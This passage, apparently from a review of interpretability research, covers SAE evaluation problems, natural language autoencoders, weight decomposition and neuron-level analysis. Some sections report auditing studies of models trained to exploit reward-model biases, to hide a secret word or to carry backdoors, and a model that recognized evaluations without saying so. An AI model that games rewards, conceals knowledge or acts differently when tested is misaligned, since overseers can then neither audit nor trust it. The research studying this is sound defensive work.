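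In the more realistic version, some features were active far more often than others. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. TopK recovered 43 percent. In a simpler version, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent and the other three recovered almost none. The failure therefore depends heavily on the SAE design, so citing only the 9 percent figure would be misleading.

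The SAEs mostly recovered the most common features. Under the probabilities in the realistic version, the most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all feature activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while missing most of the features. This matters for safety because a concept such as deception may be rare in ordinary text.

The researchers then used real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, to compare trained SAEs with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has learned the right features, these baselines should do much worse than the trained SAEs.

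| Measure | Trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing accuracy | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The "random" baseline that reached an explained variance of 0.79 could still adjust its decoder directions, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point. This left considerable room to learn, because a direction can meet that condition and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to its starting point.

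When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder completely, explained variance fell to 0.58. The editing score fell to about 0.6, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained SAEs. But probing accuracy at an L0 of 225 was 0.70 for both the frozen-decoder and trained SAEs. An SAE has tens of thousands of features, so one will often match a labelled concept by chance. This makes probing with single features an especially poor way to show that an SAE has learned meaningful ones.

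The researchers presented this as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than of SAEs, and they did not test transcoders. The results came too late to influence Google DeepMind's decision, but they support the team's view that good scores on standard measures had been weak evidence of progress.

### An old method and an unchanged model

Google DeepMind's decision was an unusual case of method turnover. When Matryoshka SAEs improved on JumpReLU SAEs, a publisher could respond by training a new suite. The linear probe doesn't produce a dictionary, so a publisher can't upgrade a suite to it, and it removes one reason for having a dictionary at all.

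The decision was also not a response to a newer decomposition method. Linear probes are older than the use of SAEs on language models, and the team had doubts about the newer transcoders as well. The team turned to new problems rather than to another way of breaking activations into features.

A change of model does not explain the loss either, because the SAEs and the linear probe were applied to the same layer of the same model, which Gemma Scope was built to cover.

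## Explaining activations in words and decomposing weights

After the probing results, researchers still needed tools that work without labelled data. In May 2026, Anthropic and Goodfire published tools that need neither labelled data nor a feature dictionary. Anthropic trained language models to describe activations in English, and Goodfire decomposed a model's weights instead of its activations. Both methods still need separate training for each model.

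### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the SAE's list of active features with a short text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

activation h → verbalizer → text z → reconstructor → rebuilt activation ĥ

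The verbalizer receives a prompt that asks it to explain a vector, with the activation inserted where one token's vector would normally go. It writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor sees only that text. It consists of the model's layers up to the one that h came from, plus a learned linear map and offset that produce ĥ. Training reduces the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

which is also the first term of the SAE's loss. The text has to be under 500 tokens long, and this limit does roughly the job of the SAE's sparsity penalty.

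The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent, but the verbalizer has to choose words, a discrete step that has no gradient, so the team trained it with reinforcement learning. In the open-model versions, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller reconstruction errors more likely. If two explanations lead to errors of 0.5 and 0.3, the second becomes more likely, even if the first is a better description.

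This loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Untrained copies of the model wrote nonsense, so the team first trained both parts on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. An extra penalty then discouraged the verbalizer from drifting too far during reinforcement learning. The NLAs explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations after the first stage and 60 to 80 percent at the end of training.

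### Auditing with and without NLAs

Anthropic first used NLAs to investigate odd behavior in its own models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's explanations mentioned that language long before the answer began, often before the prompt contained any plausible hint of it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language.

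Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a controlled test on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had deliberately trained to misbehave. They had trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and it had learned to exploit those biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. An AI agent had to discover this common cause of the model's misbehavior. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of runs, while agents without one succeeded in less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools.

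SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected those habits. The team trained both tools on general text, but the NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights already contained traces of the invented documents. In earlier work at Anthropic, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model. The team also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which an NLA readily provides.

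An auditor would normally have the model's weights but might not know which training data to look for, so the NLA's advantage is realistic. The result is good evidence that NLAs are more useful than SAEs in such an audit, although most runs failed even with an NLA. It is weaker evidence that English is a better way to break down an activation.

NLAs also picked up signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests without saying so. The explanations referred to an evaluation on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that such checks show that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. But the checks don't show that the NLA describes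 this state correctly, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe might also detect it.

### Invented details

The explanations often contain false statements. For a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that in the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64 percent of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28 percent of claims about named entities and 24 percent of claims about details. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes, and they trust a claim more if it recurs across several tokens. They can check claims about the prompt by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model is computing this way.

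*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also describes an experiment on where the errors come from. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from the usual summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had made false on purpose. A language model then judged how many of each NLA's claims were true of the text.

| Starting summaries | Variance explained at the end | True claims before reinforcement learning | True claims at the end |
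|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one's explanations contained almost nothing true. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA's explanations less accurate. One likely reason is that the explanations usually end with a paragraph about the last token, and even the false summaries quoted that token correctly. An NLA trained on this last paragraph alone explained 67 percent of the variance.

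These were small NLAs trained on a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate, even though it explained less of the variance (61 percent). But that also shows that the reconstruction score is a poor guide to the quality of the text, much as *SAEBench* found for SAEs.

Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found the same problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Chalnev's finding that an explanation could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

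### Cost and coverage

An NLA takes far more compute than an SAE. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage for a single layer took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. Using the trained NLA also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript therefore means generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, while an SAE or a probe could run on every token.

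The released versions cover four open models. The sizes below, in billions of parameters, come from the Hugging Face collection *NLA Models*, by kitft.

| Model | Layer | Verbalizer | Reconstructor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32 | 12 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41 | 27 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 71 | 47 |

Each model has an NLA for only one layer, whereas Gemma Scope covers every layer of its two main models. The choice of layer can determine what an NLA finds. In the auditing test, an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models. The successful NLA was trained on a layer just before the midpoint, where Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found a feature for reward-model bias.

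### What SAE suites contribute to NLAs

Dictionary features suggested that layer and also gave the researchers a way to check the NLA's explanations. The researchers found that the explanations agreed strongly with the active SAE features but were often more specific, which made the comparison imprecise. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator tool's wrong answer, and the NLA's explanations suggested that the model had already worked out the sum. An attribution graph built from SAE features supported this.

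An NLA can also add to an existing suite. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Lin and Chanin report that the Gemma 3 27B verbalizer sometimes produced reasonable labels when given SAE feature directions. They also used it to score existing labels. They call the work very unscientific and don't know why it sometimes succeeds. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead uses an existing suite to train a verbalizer for Gemma 3 27B, with 48,000 pairs of SAE features and their explanations as training data.

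But training an ordinary NLA uses none of a suite's weights or labels. The user also gives up features with fixed identities. An SAE always gives the same feature values for the same activation, so a researcher can count how often feature 20156 is active across a million documents. An NLA samples its words at random, so it may describe the same activation differently on the next run. Its description could also include inferences that the activation doesn't contain, which is much less likely with an SAE because its encoder is simple.

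### Splitting up the weights

SAEs, transcoders and NLAs all learn from activations, which are the results of a model's computation. Parameter decomposition works on the weights that do the computing. A weight matrix W becomes a sum of simple parts:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part, called a subcomponent, is a matrix that measures its input along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. Transcoder features also read one direction and write another, but they only have to approximate an MLP's output. Subcomponents have to add up to the model's weights, apart from a remainder Δ that training keeps small. A weight matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so they can represent computations in superposition.

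Any matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind, but a decomposition is useful only if the model needs few of its subcomponents on any given input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tests which subcomponents are needed by randomly scaling them down. A small auxiliary network gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number m between g and 1 and runs the model with the altered weights. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 may be removed, halved or left alone. Training pushes the importances down while keeping the output close to the original model's.

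Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) replaced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which took a lot of compute and was very sensitive to its settings. The researchers tested SPD on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One was a network from *Toy Models of Superposition* that stores five concepts in two dimensions. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* describes a run in which SPD had 20 subcomponents available, used one for each concept, and shrank the other 15 to almost nothing. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) then adapted the method to transformers by letting a subcomponent's importance depend on other tokens, because the same word can matter more in one position than in another.

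### From random to adversarial deletion

Random deletion can miss subcomponents that matter. Suppose subcomponent A adds 3 to the score of some next token and B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so they look unimportant, but removing only B raises it by 3. With random multipliers, the change is 3(m_A − m_B), which has an average size of 1. With 100 such pairs, random changes mostly cancel and typically total about 12, but the worst combination of multipliers could change the score by 300.

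Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore search for harmful combinations during training. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), minimizes

loss = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_stochastic + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_Δ

where the β's are constants. The first two terms measure how far the model's predictions shift under the worst multipliers found and under random ones. L_importance penalizes the number of subcomponents in use. L_frequency adds a penalty for subcomponents that are important on many tokens, which discourages a single one from doing two unrelated jobs. The last term keeps Δ small. L_adversarial and L_frequency are the main additions to SPD.

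The Goodfire team applied VPD to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model they had trained themselves. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these remained in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token. The model's normal prediction loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 with random deletions and to 2.94–3.02 when only the important subcomponents remained.

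The decomposition still falls well short of its own standard. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original's was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, compared with about 67 from setting all the weight matrices to zero. The researchers don't want complete robustness, since a thorough search can exploit faint noise in unused parts of the model, but they think much more robustness is achievable.

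The search did expose a problem with small circuits. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents were enough to raise this to 0.895, and they suggested a simple explanation in which one path carries "female" forward from "princess" and another detects the verb. But when the team searched for the worst way to alter the supposedly unimportant subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. Keeping it at 0.443 under such a search took a graph of 150 subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits, found without this kind of search, are incomplete in the same way.

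### The comparison with transcoders

The team also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and used each method to replace all four MLPs. At a given level of sparsity, VPD damaged the model's predictions less, no matter how the team counted active parts. This was partly because VPD learns to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders learn to copy each layer. When the team matched the training objectives, VPD no longer did better in every comparison, though its performance depended less on which objective they used for testing.

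VPD subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder features, but only after the team ignored importances below 0.1. VPD resisted feature splitting better, in which a larger dictionary divides one broad feature into several narrow ones. When the team varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in regular use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. If this holds for larger models, publishers would not need to release several sizes the way Google DeepMind did with Gemma Scope.

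VPD can also decompose attention layers without modification, which transcoders cannot do. In the attention layer studied, most subcomponents spread over several heads, and some had clear roles, such as directing attention to the previous token.

The researchers also changed what one subcomponent writes, which made the model complete emoticons with a surprised face. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same behavior with fewer side effects, even though the team had picked a case favorable to VPD. The edit therefore shows that the subcomponent is involved in predicting emoticons, but not that VPD is a better way to edit models.

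This work used no weights or labels from published suites. It used transcoders as a point of comparison, and took its interpretability test and the idea of an attribution graph from earlier work on dictionaries. Transcoder features can't be converted into subcomponents, because they aren't tied to particular parts of the model's weights. Someone who moved to VPD would have to label everything again.

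### Whether the new methods will last longer

NLAs seem somewhat less affected than SAEs when models are replaced. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs on models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They recovered the word in most cases by using NLAs to explain the difference between each fine-tuned model's activations and those of its original. *SAE it out loud cross model feature labeling with NLA* reports plausible explanations for 45 features of a Qwen SAE after a linear map carried them into Gemma's activation space. That test was small, and a new model family would normally still need a new NLA.

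The recipe for NLAs is already changing. By November 2026, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) was using the May version, retrained on Qwen3-8B, as a baseline and testing whether explanations reveal facts such as a writer's native language. A better recipe would make the released NLAs less attractive, but their users would lose less than SAE users do, because there are no numbered features to relabel and the replacement would also write English. Measurements would not carry over as easily, because a figure such as 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified depends on the particular NLA.

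Parameter decomposition is tied more closely to one model because its parts must add up to that model's weights. After fine-tuning, Δ could absorb the difference and keep the sum exact, but the old importances might no longer be right. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing only the change in the weights, which they haven't yet tried. The method has also gone through three versions since 2025. In the announcement of VPD, which the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) reproduces, the team described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". In its *Paper Summary*, Goodfire nevertheless expects further changes on the way to larger models. A large suite made with VPD today would therefore face a considerable risk that the method will change.

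It is debatable how much parameter decomposition differs from activation decomposition. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, presented it as a response to problems that had built up around SAEs and related methods. In Sharkey's view, one difference is that it treats mechanisms rather than features as the basic units of a network. Adam Shai, a commenter, replaced "parameter" with "activation" in a passage of the essay and argued that it read just as well. Shai asked why decomposing parameters is fundamentally different if researchers already explain models by decomposing activations into parts and tracing circuits between them. Sharkey denied having called it a new paradigm and agreed that it keeps most of the earlier ideas, but still expected it to clear up confusion about terms such as "feature".

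VPD, published a year later, mostly supports Shai. It still looks for a long list of directions with few in use at a time, and researchers still interpret each one by reading the texts that activate it. VPD does differ in resisting feature splitting, but so far the evidence for this comes only from small models. The owner of a transcoder suite can adapt dashboards, labelling methods and attribution graphs to the new parts, but has to replace the trained features even though the underlying ideas have hardly changed.

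## Reading the model's own neurons

Every method described so far trains something new, because researchers thought a model's own neurons were too tangled to read. In late 2026 several researchers argued that this view was wrong, at least for current models. If they are right, anyone who wants to understand an MLP can study its neurons without training a dictionary first.

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as SAE features. This holds for neuron activations but not for the coordinates of the MLP's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski found similar evidence in Gemma 3 4B, where their transcoders resembled the MLP mainly through features that match single neurons.

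Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* brought the argument to a wide audience in October. Cammarata works at Goodfire and had earlier helped produce some of the best-known evidence against readable neurons.

### A second look at the early evidence

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. One of its neurons responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article about the essay, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

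Another example seemed to show superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car in a combination of these neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that no later neuron reads this combination. Superposition is useful to a network only if a later part of the network can separate the overlapping concepts, so this finding removes most of the reason to think the circuit shows superposition. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

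InceptionV1's last layer also seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes were interpretable too. The smallest versions had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car. This doesn't fit the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run short of neurons, because the smallest versions should then have mixed unrelated concepts the most.

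These experiments give good reason to doubt that superposition made InceptionV1 hard to read. They are weaker evidence about other networks, and they rely on Cammarata's own judgments of what is interpretable. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports the opposite for AlexNet, an even older image model, where principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. AlexNet's old architecture might also explain this result, but Cammarata's explanation concerns problems in deep networks, and AlexNet has only eight layers.

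Even without superposition, a model's neurons might not be readable. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a model's concepts might lie at right angles to one another without lining up with its neurons. The case for reading neurons in language models therefore needs evidence beyond the absence of superposition.

### What counts as one job

In most current language models, a neuron takes two readings of its input x and multiplies them:

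a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

It then adds a × w to the residual stream. The vectors g, u and w are fixed after training. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, close to zero for very negative numbers and close to the number itself for large positive ones. If g · x = 4 and u · x = −3, the activation a is about −11.8. If g · x is −4 instead, a is only about 0.2. So g · x acts as a gate, and when the gate is open, u · x determines the sign of a. A neuron can therefore add w or subtract it. These two directions may serve different functions, so researchers count them separately, as the neuron's two poles.

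In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron in their one-layer model 0 points out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to both better tools and newer models, but the estimate doesn't show how much each contributed.

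The offshoots come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect a wider range of related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training would probably call it polysemantic.

The 90 percent figure depends on how weak an activation the auditor includes, as Cammarata acknowledges, because weak activations tend to cover more topics. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Auditing errors can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. An automated tool listed some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often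 detecting that "boat" came next. In small samples limited to strong activations, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97 percent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

A deeper problem is that people are good at finding connections after the fact. A reader who accepts "iy" and "do it yourself" as one job could also find a single job for many neurons that don't have one. Two things can help guard against this: tracking how the neuron develops during training, and writing down what it does, then using that description to predict new cases.

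### Goodfire's tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

A Goodfire team that included Cammarata did this in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

The team first checked whether weak activations matter. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent, so it is reasonable to focus on strong activations when describing what a neuron usually does. But a small average rise can hide large rises on a few tokens. If the normal loss were 2, a 2.9 percent rise would be 0.058, which could also come from a rise of 5.8 on one token in a hundred and no change on the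 rest.

They then counted each neuron's functions by examining its circuits. For a given activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected, and they grouped similar circuits into "modes". Passages that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if they involve the same computation. Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

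Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each, which the team tested in several ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token where it fires strongly. Putting these values back into the network recovered 73 percent of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. If that damage were a loss increase of 0.10, for example, the simulated values would reduce it to 0.027.
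- **Writing new inputs.** A model used the description to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes detection fairly easy. A judge told that a neuron responds to Colorado can reject nearly every random passage, but might do much worse on passages about Utah or Denver. Paulo and colleagues' dictionary features scored lower on a similar test, but with a different judge and different passages, so the gap doesn't show that neurons are easier to describe. Simulation is stronger evidence, because a vague description would not be enough to predict the right values at the right tokens.

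All of these results also depend on the texts used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) wants to see the same tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, and made-up patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The objection applies equally to SAE labels, and it seems right for safety work, where the behavior of interest may appear only on unusual inputs.

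### The J-lens

Two posts from Anthropic's Fellows Program, both dated November 23, focus more on what a neuron contributes to the output. A neuron always writes along the same vector, w. To find out how the rest of the model uses that vector, the researchers used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

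A small change to the residual stream at one layer passes through the remaining layers and shifts the stream at the last one, from which the model computes its scores for the next token. For small changes the relation is nearly linear, so a matrix of slopes, called a Jacobian, can describe it. The slopes differ from one prompt to another. To find a vector's general effect, the J-lens averages them:

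J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's stream at the same token or a later one. The average covers these pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. To read a vector h, researchers apply this matrix and then the model's usual final steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U is the matrix that turns the final stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, norm is the usual rescaling, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the vector tends to make the model output, now or later.

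Suppose a vector raises the score for "John" by 3, 2 and 1 on three prompts, and changes the score for "Paul" by 4, −3 and −1. On the first prompt alone, "Paul" comes out ahead. The averages are 2 for "John" and 0 for "Paul", so the lens lists "John". (These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the rescaling.)

The lens reads only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model. Elie's *J-space, open models* found that the lens also depends on the text used for the average, in experiments that an AI agent ran with little supervision. On a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, two lenses fitted to the same model scored about 0.997, while lenses for different models scored 0.5 to 0.7. Each model therefore needs its own lens, although fitting one takes much less work than training a dictionary.

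The lens already has a successor, the J++ lens, described in Ayonrinde and Lindsey's *Circuits Updates* (October 2026). It groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It is still one matrix per layer, so a user can swap it in without changing anything else.

### What neurons write

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses the J-lens to reconsider three reasons for abandoning neurons: that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that representations change between layers, and that facts are spread across many neurons.

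Their example of the first is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of a Gospel. Both answers begin with "John" (John the Ripper and the apostle John), and the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

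This figure measures something narrower than Cammarata's 90 percent. The "John" neuron has a single effect, but someone who uses it as a detector will get hits from both hacking and religion. The count could also miss concepts that the lens can't express in one token. The finding shows that most neurons have a readable effect on the output, which is what someone tracing a circuit needs, but it doesn't show that most neurons detect one thing.

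Shone and Dunlap tested whether representations change between layers by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Shone and Dunlap also agreed with the older work that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still read how the model recalled it.

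### Neurons against trained tools

The second post, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings. Neither method required training or labeled examples.

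These neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs had failed in much the same way in Google DeepMind's probing tests. This matters less for neurons, because they need no extra training and the main alternative when there are no labels is keyword search.

Steering went better, with a chosen neuron's output vector, added to the residual stream, changing a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find backdoors and other hidden problems that researchers had deliberately trained into test models. The auditor compared each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. In another case study, most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to hide hazardous cybersecurity knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons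 helped show how.

### How many neurons a reader has to follow

Even if most neurons are readable, too many of them may be at work at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each model has to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

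| Dense model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, a dense model (one without experts), the share of active neurons kept fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, still far above Goodfire's 7.8 percent. The gap is partly because Goodfire left alone the "shared expert", a small MLP in each layer that processes every token. With the shared expert included, the Qwen model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12 percent were enough.

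The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly code to one expert, all of that expert's neurons will seem to specialize in code. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. But inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

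By comparison, Anthropic's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku uses only a few hundred features per token. This comparison makes the CLT look better than it is, because its reconstructions are far from exact, and a researcher who studies one behavior needs only the neurons that affect it. Still, nobody will follow a whole computation by hand through hundreds of thousands of neurons. The high count weakens Goodfire's claim about sparsity much more than its claim about descriptions, because it is not evidence that the individual neurons are unreadable.

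### Superposition in the residual stream

The dispute over neurons doesn't settle whether models use superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not among the neurons of a typical well-trained model working near its capacity. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.

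Gemma 2 2B illustrates the second reason. Its 26 layers have about 240,000 neurons, which all write to the same residual stream of 2,304 numbers. Some of their output directions must therefore overlap, even if each neuron has only one function.

Linsefors also cites a result from VPD, Goodfire's method for decomposing weights, in which the MLPs had fewer active subcomponents than they had neurons. If the MLPs held many more concepts than neurons, we would expect more active subcomponents than neurons. The result is suggestive, but it comes from one small model, and VPD's training penalizes using many subcomponents.

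If Linsefors is right, SAEs are still useful in the residual stream, where directions overlap and both attention and the MLPs add their outputs. The J-lens can partly replace them, but only for concepts with one-token names.

### Critics and commercial interests

Some people wanted the essay treated as the most important AI paper of the year, while others dismissed it outright. *Media Monitor* lists several critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability.

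Potts's criticism fits the essay, which is presented as a working hypothesis, better than the studies that followed in November. Hilton's is harder to answer, because knowing what each neuron responds to is much less than knowing how a model reaches a decision. Cammarata has said that some people took the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. If many concepts exist only as combinations, researchers will again need a way to find them, and dictionaries are one candidate.

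Goodfire also has money at stake because it sells interpretability products. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's financial interest is a reason to give more weight to evidence from outside the company. Arora and colleagues published before the essay, and the Anthropic Fellows worked on different models with a different method. Both support the view that neurons are useful units, though neither tested the 90 percent estimate. The group behind inneratom-ai plans to test it next.

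### What this would mean for trained suites

If neurons are good enough for studying MLPs, transcoders and MLP-output SAEs lose most of their purpose for every model they cover. This would apply to Gemma Scope 2 as well as the older suites, and training a better dictionary would not restore the lost value.

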